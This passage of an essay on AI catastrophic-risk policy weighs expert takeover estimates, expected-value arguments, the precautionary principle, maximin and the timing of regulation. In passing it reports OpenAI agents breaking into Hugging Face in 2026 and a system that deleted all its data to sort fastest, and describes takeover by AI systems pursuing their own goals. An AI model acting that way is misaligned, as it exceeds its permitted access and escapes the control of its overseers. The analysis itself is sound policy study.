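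Two months later Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave an estimate for a much shorter period. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he said the danger of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, and he gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year unless they slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, points out that he was speaking as a private citizen.

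Christiano's takeover is a different event from Hubinger's extinction. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano described a world in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge, and a person trying to stop them would have no more success than one trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but many could still survive.

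| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Varies with the question | 5 or 10 per cent |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10 per cent |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10 per cent |

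The basis for these numbers is weak. Jake Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people hear Hubinger's 10 per cent as an expert measurement, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, would partly agree. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years but said such numbers "are all just gut feelings". At other times he has called 10 per cent reasonable and, in a 2024 remark quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), put the risk at more than half.

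Breaking an estimate into parts lets people examine and dispute each part, but it doesn't make the estimate better tested. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord reached his estimate of a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe over a century by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that it leads to catastrophe.

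People who accept such figures don't need an argument about small risks to justify action. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The low-probability argument matters mainly for doubters. Someone who thinks Hubinger overestimates the danger a hundredfold would still put the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

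### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you grant him any fixed chance of telling the truth, he can name a number of lives large enough to make paying him look like the better bet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. They use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of vast outcomes outweigh everything else.

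Governments can face a version of this problem. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, recounts an example from the judge Richard Posner. Some scientists had suggested there was a tiny chance that a particle accelerator would create a kind of matter that would collapse the Earth into a very dense ball. Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. Even a one in a million chance of extinction would then have an expected cost of at least $600 million, so merely suggesting such a risk could be enough to stop an experiment.

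Most people would prefer a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. If they keep making this trade, they end up with a chance close to zero of saving an astronomical number. They then have to accept that gamble or explain which step was a mistake, and it is surprisingly hard to say which step that is.

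Phillips-Robins replies that the larger a policy's promised benefit, the less credible the promise. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be true, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. On some models, credibility falls so fast that a larger promise is worth less in expectation than a smaller one. He wants officials to start with the numbers, but also to be able to defend a policy in plain words whenever they depend on a tiny chance of a huge effect.

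That is a good answer to the mugger, and it weakens the argument based on Bostrom's 10 to the power of 16 lives more than the one based on the eight billion people who already exist. A 1 in 1,000 probability is also not tiny by the standards of public safety. Dutch engineers designed some of their sea defences for a storm expected once in 10,000 years. But a programme that removed 1 per cent of a 1 in 1,000 risk would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Engineers can use records of past floods to estimate the chance that a dike will prevent a disaster, but people working on superintelligence have no such records.

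A blunter solution is to treat every risk below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within the day, because such men ignore that risk. American agencies sometimes round small risks down to zero too, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed this in some circumstances. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how people divide it up. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 100,000 in any one year, so under Buffon's rule a government planning one year at a time would ignore a danger that a government planning for the century would have to take into account.

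### Thorstad's arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but says people have miscalculated. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that saving humanity this century is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it in the next one.

Suppose every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and count the value of one century of human life as one unit. The expected value is 0.8 units for this century, 0.64 for the next, 0.512 for the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would raise the total to 5, a gain of one century's worth of value. Removing 1 per cent of this century's risk would therefore add about a year's worth. These gains are the same at any constant level of risk.

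This is far below Bostrom's figures. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad attributes the difference to three mistakes: confusing the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future, ignoring the other dangers humanity would still face, and assuming that the population will stay near the most the planet can support. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk of extinction below about 1 in 540,000 per century. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in the next century.

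Defenders of the larger figures reply that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which some call the time of perils. They say the risk could fall almost to zero and stay there if people survive this period, perhaps with the help of a superintelligence that does what they want. That is possible, but the risk would have to fall enormously and remain low through every later change of technology and government, and Thorstad reasonably asks for an argument that it will. His calculation weakens the case for protecting people alive now much less, because extinction this century would kill them whatever happened in the next.

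### Other catastrophes, and policies that may not work

If a small chance of disaster justifies action on AI, it justifies action on pandemics and nuclear war too. Shulman and Thornley accept this and propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on all three. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion. Most of that is for vaccines, protective equipment and the detection of new diseases, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The other dangers are therefore a reason to compare what the money would achieve against each, and AI may well get a modest share.

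A harder version of the objection applies when both action and inaction could lead to catastrophe. AI might destroy humanity or might design the cure that saves it, so slowing AI down lowers some risks and raises others. Even safety work can have side effects. Christiano helped invent a way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which greatly sped up the race to build AI.

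Uncertainty about the direction of an effect shrinks its expected value quickly. If a programme has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one hundredth and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the 80,000 expected lives in the original example fall to 1,600.

Shulman and Thornley assume that their whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of their estimate of the risk. To defend this, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that are like ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The claim is plausible, but no evidence supports that particular number. At the rate in Jones's much more pessimistic baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, roughly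 a twentieth as much.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley advise against basing government policy on the distant future, although they think about it more than most people do. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming disaster, even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would not accept that, so Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

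They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, a deliberately low figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, which gives $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, and this share alone is more than the $400 billion cost.

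The case for some action therefore holds even without counting future generations or foreigners, but it depends on how effective the package is. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test on these cautious assumptions. With the values the paper treats as more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

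By the same method, the answer also depends heavily on the price of the policy. At $14.2 million a life, a $10 billion programme on AI pays for itself if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by about 1 in 480,000. If the original risk is 1 in 1,000, the programme has to remove about 0.2 per cent of that risk. Spending 1 per cent of American GDP for a single year, about $300 billion, would have to remove about 6 per cent of it. If the risk is 10 per cent, as Hubinger believes, the same spending would have to remove only about 0.06 per cent. People who disagree about the size of the risk might therefore agree on a research budget but disagree completely about a policy as expensive as a long pause in AI development.

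## What does the precautionary principle require when the probability is unknown?

In its best-known legal form, the precautionary principle requires only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This justifies policy work on superintelligence, and it supports binding rules whose burdens are small compared with the harm they might prevent. Justifying a ban requires a stronger version of the principle, which international courts have mostly not accepted and which does not make clear what to do when the ban itself could have serious downsides.

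### Four versions of the principle

In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration on the environment and development. Its Principle 15 bars governments from delaying cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is unsettled. The reason is that proof can come too late. In 1991, when the evidence for man-made climate change was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for it. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. Druzin and colleagues, who quote him, think the same applies to AI.

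Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing action, but it doesn't specify what governments must do. Some lawyers interpret it as requiring more, and some other agreements go further, so people who invoke "the precautionary principle" may mean any of four things.

| Version | Rule | What it would mean for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A government may restrict something before anyone has proved it dangerous | A country may limit advanced AI and defend the limit against trade complaints |
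| No excuse | Uncertainty alone is no reason to delay cost-effective measures | A minister who opposes a rule needs a better reason than the lack of proof |
| Duty to act | A government must take measures against a plausible threat | A state that leaves developers unregulated breaks the law |
| Burden of proof | Whoever wants to do something dangerous must first show that it is safe | Nobody may release a system until its developer has shown that it is safe |

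Trade law already permits some precaution. In 2001, in a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted that a country may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted the most advanced AI could therefore cite the researchers who fear extinction, even if most of their colleagues disagreed.

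Shifting the burden of proof is much more demanding. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understtheir possible harm. In 1995 the judge Christopher Weeramantry defended shifting the burden in a dissent about French nuclear tests, because whoever causes a danger may hold most of the information about it. That describes AI companies well. But Druzin and colleagues go as far as the Charter, and would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. Drug regulators also put the burden on the company, but ask it only to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Paracetamol is sold even though scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Nobody fully understands any large AI model, so the stricter test would remove even today's chatbots from sale.

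### Does international law already oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that it does. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Many AI experts warn of human extinction. Others disagree, but the probability is not zero.
2. Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so the level of alarm among experts is enough to bring the precautionary principle into play.
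3. The principle covers more than the environment. States have written it into agreements on chemicals and biotechnology, and the Rio declaration itself put human beings at the centre of its concerns.
4. It is a general principle of international law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.
5. It requires action. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
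6. Under the right to life, states must also protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
7. Therefore states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Several authorities reject the claim that the principle is general law. In a 1998 case about beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's appeal body found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel on genetically modified products added in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks the principle does create a duty to act, but he wrote in 2007 that the duty extends only to the environment. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills beside a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach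 might help to interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues cite all of these, mostly in footnotes.

Courts have since given the precautionary principle more support. The law of the sea tribunal held in 2024 that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice included precaution in the due diligence that states owe on climate change. But both opinions concern the environment, where hardly anyone now disputes that the principle has some legal weight, and applying them to AI still requires an argument by analogy.

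The right to life may be the better route, since human rights bodies already exist to hear complaints, but the required evidence is an obstacle. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Nobody could show that superintelligence poses such a risk. Druzin and colleagues reply that the court has been less strict about dangers to the public at large, such as waste tips and reservoirs close to people's homes. They also point out that in 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat to Australian islanders from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. However, the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government that expects superintelligence in 2040 could also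 argue that it still has time to protect people.

Enforcement would be difficult too. The United States has ratified the covenant but does not let individuals complain to the committee that oversees it, and China has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, and that violating it damages a state's reputation. If they are right, campaigners would have a better argument, but still no court with power over the main developers. The duty they propose also leaves states largely free to choose how to meet it, and the article does not discuss what form the regulation should take.

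### When nobody can give a probability

Lawyers can establish that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction without settling how much precaution is enough. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) addresses that problem in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The problem goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as examples of uncertainty. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Later writers call this kind of uncertainty Knightian or deep uncertainty.

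One rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who didn't know the odds would take the second.

Maximin looks much less sensible when the safe choice means giving up something valuable. The philosopher John Rawls therefore recommended it only in special circumstances, and Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on them:

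- nobody can give reliable probabilities;
- the person choosing cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that this person could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which excludes cases such as a magician threatening to destroy the world. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster had earlier argued for applying maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying the rule to particular technologies.

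Sunstein became known partly for attacking the precautionary principle, but in 2006 he proposed two narrower versions of it. For irreversible harm, he would have governments pay extra to keep their options open while they learn more. For catastrophic harm, he would have them give special weight to the worst case and build in a margin of safety, even if they cannot say how likely the harm is. Under both versions, regulators should choose the cheapest effective measures and consider that money spent on precautions can also be lost irreversibly and that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

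The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) goes further in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calling AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too baseless to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact odds. He also supports SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed two weeks later, as a small step in the right direction.

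He also maintains that the estimates have some basis. Forecasters can look at fields where AI already outperforms people, at animals driven to extinction by more capable species, and at systems that did what their makers asked in a way nobody wanted, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all because that was quickest. They can then estimate the probability of each step towards extinction and multiply. This fits badly with his case for maximin. If the estimates are good enough to multiply, a government can use them to compare expected losses and doesn't need maximin, and if they aren't, multiplying them adds nothing. He also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or higher, but the 2023 survey found a bare majority at most.

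Tokson concedes that regulation might be a mistake if it held back benefits larger than the harms, and this concession weakens Tokson's argument more than it first appears to.

### What happens when regulation has a large cost

Suppose AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous, and that regulation removes the danger completely but causes a loss of 10, in any unit.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst case |
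|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not regulate | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A government that follows maximin will regulate, because regulating loses 10 at worst and doing nothing could lose 1,000. To compare expected losses instead, it needs a probability *p* that AI is dangerous. The expected loss from doing nothing is 1,000*p*, so regulation is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

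Now suppose that regulation would also forgo 1,000 of benefit if AI is safe, perhaps because a superintelligence would have cured most diseases.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 1,010 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Do not regulate | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst cases are now almost equal. Read literally, maximin favours doing nothing, but it would favour regulation again if the lost benefit were 980 instead of 1,000. Nobody can estimate the benefits of superintelligence to within 2 per cent, so in practice maximin can no longer settle the choice. The decision then depends on the probability, and the threshold for regulating rises from 1 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

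People who fear extinction will object that no lost benefit could be as bad as everyone dying. If the harm is 1,000,000 and the lost benefit is still 1,000, maximin favours regulation, and so does expected value at any probability above about 0.1 per cent. This is a good objection if regulation removes the danger. But the result then depends on how much worse extinction is than a world without superintelligence, which is a question about values that we cannot settle with maximin.

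Sunstein thinks maximin fails in three situations: when following it means losing large benefits, which he calls "miracles", when eliminating the worst case is very expensive, and when eliminating it creates new dangers of unknown probability. He imagines a society that faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and twenty serious dangers of known probability, some as high as 90 per cent. If the society spends its money on eliminating even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to address dangers that are very likely.

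Yet Sunstein is more cautious than this suggests. He thinks strong measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." This is in tension with his earlier warning that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains. He admits that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and that judgement is needed.

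### Do officials ever know nothing about the odds?

Phillips-Robins thinks that deep uncertainty makes no sense as a basis for policy. A person at a crossing may refuse to say how likely a car is to hit them, but they still have to cross or wait, and either choice implies a view of the odds. Likewise, a minister who does nothing about AI is acting on an implied view of the risk. The economist Milton Friedman used the same reasoning to deny any real difference between risk and uncertainty.

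Sunstein argues that being able to infer probabilities from someone's decisions does not mean that they know the odds. An observer could work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea of them. Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

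Sunstein is right that having to choose does not give anyone knowledge. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare, and he proposes what he calls breakeven analysis for acting on partial knowledge. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having, even if nobody can narrow that range.

The same method helps with superintelligence. Serious estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 to figures above 10 per cent for much shorter periods. In the first table, regulation that costs 10 is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 per cent. That threshold is inside the range of estimates, so people who trust different forecasters will disagree about the regulation. If it cost only 2, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent, and even the median superforecaster should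 support it. But both thresholds assume that the regulation removes the whole danger. If the regulation that costs 2 removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and people would disagree again.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's older complaint was that the principle, taken seriously, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins gives several examples, including research on new viruses, which might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and missile defence, which might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. AI poses the same dilemma, so a rule against any action that could end in catastrophe would leave officials with no options.

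He adds that maximin would make a regulator reject a heart drug that was expected to save thousands of lives if there was a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials had missed a serious side effect. Setting a minimum probability would avoid this, but officials would then need numbers, and in his view they might as well use them for a full cost-benefit analysis. The principle also gives them little help in choosing between policies beyond "Do something!", because no measure can rule out a pandemic completely and the worst case remains whatever they do.

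These objections are strong against a rule that treats every possible catastrophe as decisive, but weaker against Principle 15, which calls only for cost-effective measures. Cost-effectiveness is a weaker test than cost-benefit analysis because it requires finding the cheapest way to reach a goal, without considering whether the goal is worth the cost. A government therefore still has to decide how much safety it wants, and Phillips-Robins is right that the principle doesn't specify this.

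He acknowledges that his own method also has trouble with catastrophes. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, and people dislike risk in the way economists usually assume, the expected loss can become infinite, which would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Officials can avoid this result by capping the loss, for instance at the value they put on human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. This is another reason he advises defending a policy in words as well as numbers. For extreme risks, that advice is fairly close to Sunstein's appeal to judgement.

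### The cost of too much caution

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the precautionary principle has a conservative bias, because people who invoke it count the risks of a new technology and forget the risks of going without it. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution in countries that burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. He also blames it for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth that Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, could have prevented.

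His third example is the suspension of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine in Denmark and elsewhere over rare blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots than the vaccine. This example is less clear, because Denmark had the epidemic largely under control and had other vaccines, so the suspension did much less harm there than it would have in a country with neither. Depending on the alternatives, the same decision can be sensible or deadly.

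Boudry does not think this history settles the matter for AI. He accepts a principle against catastrophes, is open to regulation, and would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He writes that if the worried experts are right, not even immortality would be worth gambling civilisation for. But he doubts that they are right, because today's systems did not evolve by natural selection and so have no drive to survive or dominate. In Gardiner's terms, he is disputing whether the threat is realistic. Some of his readers replied that a system without such a drive can still do harm while single-mindedly pursuing a task, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. That incident is evidence that AI systems do not simply wait for instructions, but it does not show that they seek power for its own sake.

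Industry has proposed a rival to the precautionary principle, called the innovation principle. In 2013 a group of chief executives, from companies including BASF and Bayer, asked the European Union to consider the effect on innovation whenever it considered precautionary laws. This is hard to object to, since it only asks officials to count the lost benefits. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, went further in 2019. They argued that most innovations bring large benefits and modest, reversible risks, so governments should generally let them go ahead and deal with problems as they appear. Druzin and colleagues quote the pair's warning that precaution towards AI would undermine economic growth and social progress. The argument suits most software, but applying it to superintelligence would require evidence that the harm there would also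 be modest and reversible, which people dispute.

Delay could also lead to the deaths of people now alive. If a superintelligence could have prevented all of the roughly 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, or nearly 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a superintelligence could prevent only half of the daily deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percentage points.

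This objection is serious against a long ban but weak against a short pause that reduces the risk. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is more than ten times the 0.8 points, so if he is right, removing a tenth of the risk would be more than enough to justify a year of delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.38 per cent should reject the same delay, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer people than might die because of the delay. The objection does not apply to policy work that causes no delay.

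### One decision or a hundred?

People who apply the principle also have to decide whether to apply it to each action separately or to many actions together. Suppose a government requires precaution whenever an action carries more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and companies release a hundred AI models, each adding a 0.1 per cent chance. No single release reaches the threshold, so the government allows all of them, even though together they carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent.

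Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the principle doesn't specify whether to assess releases one at a time or as a series. An official who applies it correctly to one release sees a tiny risk and a considerable benefit, and may conclude that caution is not even permissible, while an official who applies it correctly to the whole series may conclude that caution is required. Given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh expects them to assess releases one at a time.

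The problem is clearest for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, in which AI gradually weakens many connected systems until an ordinary shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without trouble because a bank that runs short can borrow from the others, but then one failure spreads to all of them. No single decision causes the disaster, so there is no obvious moment for precaution. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well societies would withstand a shock, as central banks now test the banking system.

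Kasirzadeh's other category is decisive risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The precautionary principle fits decisive risk better if somebody can identify the dangerous step in advance, such as letting an AI system design its successor without supervision. But Vredenburgh points out that decisive risks can also build up through many small choices, since each slightly more capable system may add a little danger.

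Fisheries authorities limit the total catch for each season because no single boat would empty the sea, but many together could. Governments could limit the total risk from AI in the same way, but they would need to measure how much risk each model adds, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Policy work, binding limits or a ban

The "no excuse" version of the principle is enough to justify policy work. Studying dangerous abilities, training inspectors and drafting a treaty cost little and give up almost none of AI's benefits, so the second table does not apply to them. A government could still decline to fund this work because it has better uses for the money, but it could not justify declining on the grounds that the danger is unproven.

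Binding limits need more support, because they burden people who may be doing nothing wrong. Their defenders have to show that the threat is credible and that the rule would reduce it enough to justify the burden. Boudry's ban on releasing self-replicating agents is a good candidate, since few useful products depend on letting AI copy itself freely. Another is requiring developers to show that their most capable systems are reasonably safe, which would shift the burden of proof for a few systems without requiring anyone to fully understand them. A country could probably defend such rules under trade law, even if international law does not yet oblige it to adopt them.

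Whether maximin supports a ban depends on what the ban covers. The second table describes a ban on all advanced AI, where maximin gives no useful answer and expected value favours the ban only if disaster is more likely than not. A ban on superintelligence alone might sacrifice far less. If narrower systems could provide 900 of the 1,000 units of benefit, the worst case under a ban would be a loss of 110, compared with 1,000 without one. Maximin would then clearly favour the ban, and expected value would favour it at any probability of disaster above 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement about a ban therefore concerns how much people could benefit from AI that stops short of superintelligence.

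These figures hold only if the ban works. If a less careful country might build superintelligence despite the ban, the loss of 1,000 is possible with the ban too. Maximin would then give a government no reason to prefer the ban, and the case for it would depend on how much it lowers the probability of disaster.

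## When is it better to act early, and when to wait for evidence?

Governments should act without firm evidence if the danger could arrive before the evidence does, or if the chance to act will soon disappear. They should wait if early measures would be hard to undo and it will probably become clear within a few years whether they are needed. By this test, reporting rules and trained inspectors are worth having now. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to judge, because people disagree about whether the ban or superintelligence itself would be harder to undo.

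Even a serious danger may not need action yet. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. That is as bad as almost any outcome in this dispute and far more certain, but nobody thinks governments should start work on it now, because people will know much more in a million years and will still have plenty of time.

### Ord on when to do which work

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, Ord asks when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good. He begins with a reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another danger was more urgent, that regulation mattered more than engineering, or that ordinary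 AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

He also gave four reasons to start early:

- Changing course. A movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes less if somebody notices in the second year instead of the twentieth.
- Improving skills and organisations. Someone who takes a degree at twenty has longer to use it than someone who takes it at fifty.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting people, some of whom recruit others, could bring in a hundred hours of work later.
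- Serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are.

Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while expanding the movement or improving its direction might be worth ten times as much. A movement that grows by 10 per cent a year is almost eleven times as large after 25 years, which could account for a factor of ten. Surveys at the time put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

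Ord's advice looks about half right today. Much of the technical research of 2014 concerned idealised agents with explicit goals, and it has had little bearing on the language models that companies later built. But Christiano and his colleagues published their method of training AI on people's ratings in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so early technical work can matter a great deal, for better or worse. One reader of the essay objected that a movement needs something to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. Ord had partly allowed for this, since he wanted some early research to show whether the risk was credible and to win the field academic respect.

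Of his reasons, he was least sure of serial depth, the need to do some steps in order, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. It matters more in government. A country usually has to pass a law before it can settle the technical standards, settle the standards before inspectors can learn to apply them, and have inspectors before it can punish anybody. Hiring more lawyers does not let it do all of this at once, which is partly why Europe's AI Act will take seven years to go from proposal to full effect.

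Ord no longer plans around a wait of 25 to 35 years. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80 per cent range as 3 to 100 years. He later told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he could not rule out the next nine months. He wants governments to guard against an early arrival and also to build institutions and treaties that may take many years. As with most insurance, some of that effort will prove unnecessary whichever date is right.

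### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Mass traffic deaths and exhaust fumes came later, when whole cities depended on cars.

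Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than early regulation of everything. This favours both flexible rules and flexible technology. For example, a company can change or withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

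Superintelligence could make the later part of the dilemma much worse, because a system that has escaped control may be impossible to change. The earlier part may be easier than it was with cars, because people can study weaker AI systems first.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real, that it would do harm of 1,000 if so, and that precautions costing 10 would remove it completely. Never acting has an expected cost of 50, so acting now for 10 is better than never acting. But suppose the government could wait one period and then learn whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government saves the 10. If it is, there is some chance *q* that disaster strikes before the government can act.

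Expected cost of waiting = 0.05 × [1,000*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 0.5 + 49.5*q*

If *q* is 10 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of about 5.5 and is better than acting now. If *q* is 30 per cent, the expected loss is about 15.4 and waiting is worse. Waiting and acting now are equally good when *q* is about 19 per cent. The advantage of waiting is an example of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Sunstein had option value in mind when he advised governments to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm.

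How long a government can wait therefore depends on how soon the danger might arrive. If a dangerous superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, *q* would reach 19 per cent after about ten and a half years. At 10 per cent a year, it would take two years.

The break-even point also moves a great deal when the other assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
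|---|---|
| None | 19 per cent |
| The danger is real with probability 2 per cent | 49 per cent |
| The danger is real with probability 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Precautions cost 30 | 59 per cent |
| Waiting reveals the truth only half the time, and the government acts if still in doubt | 10 per cent |
| The government recovers 8 of the 10 if the danger is not real | 4 per cent |

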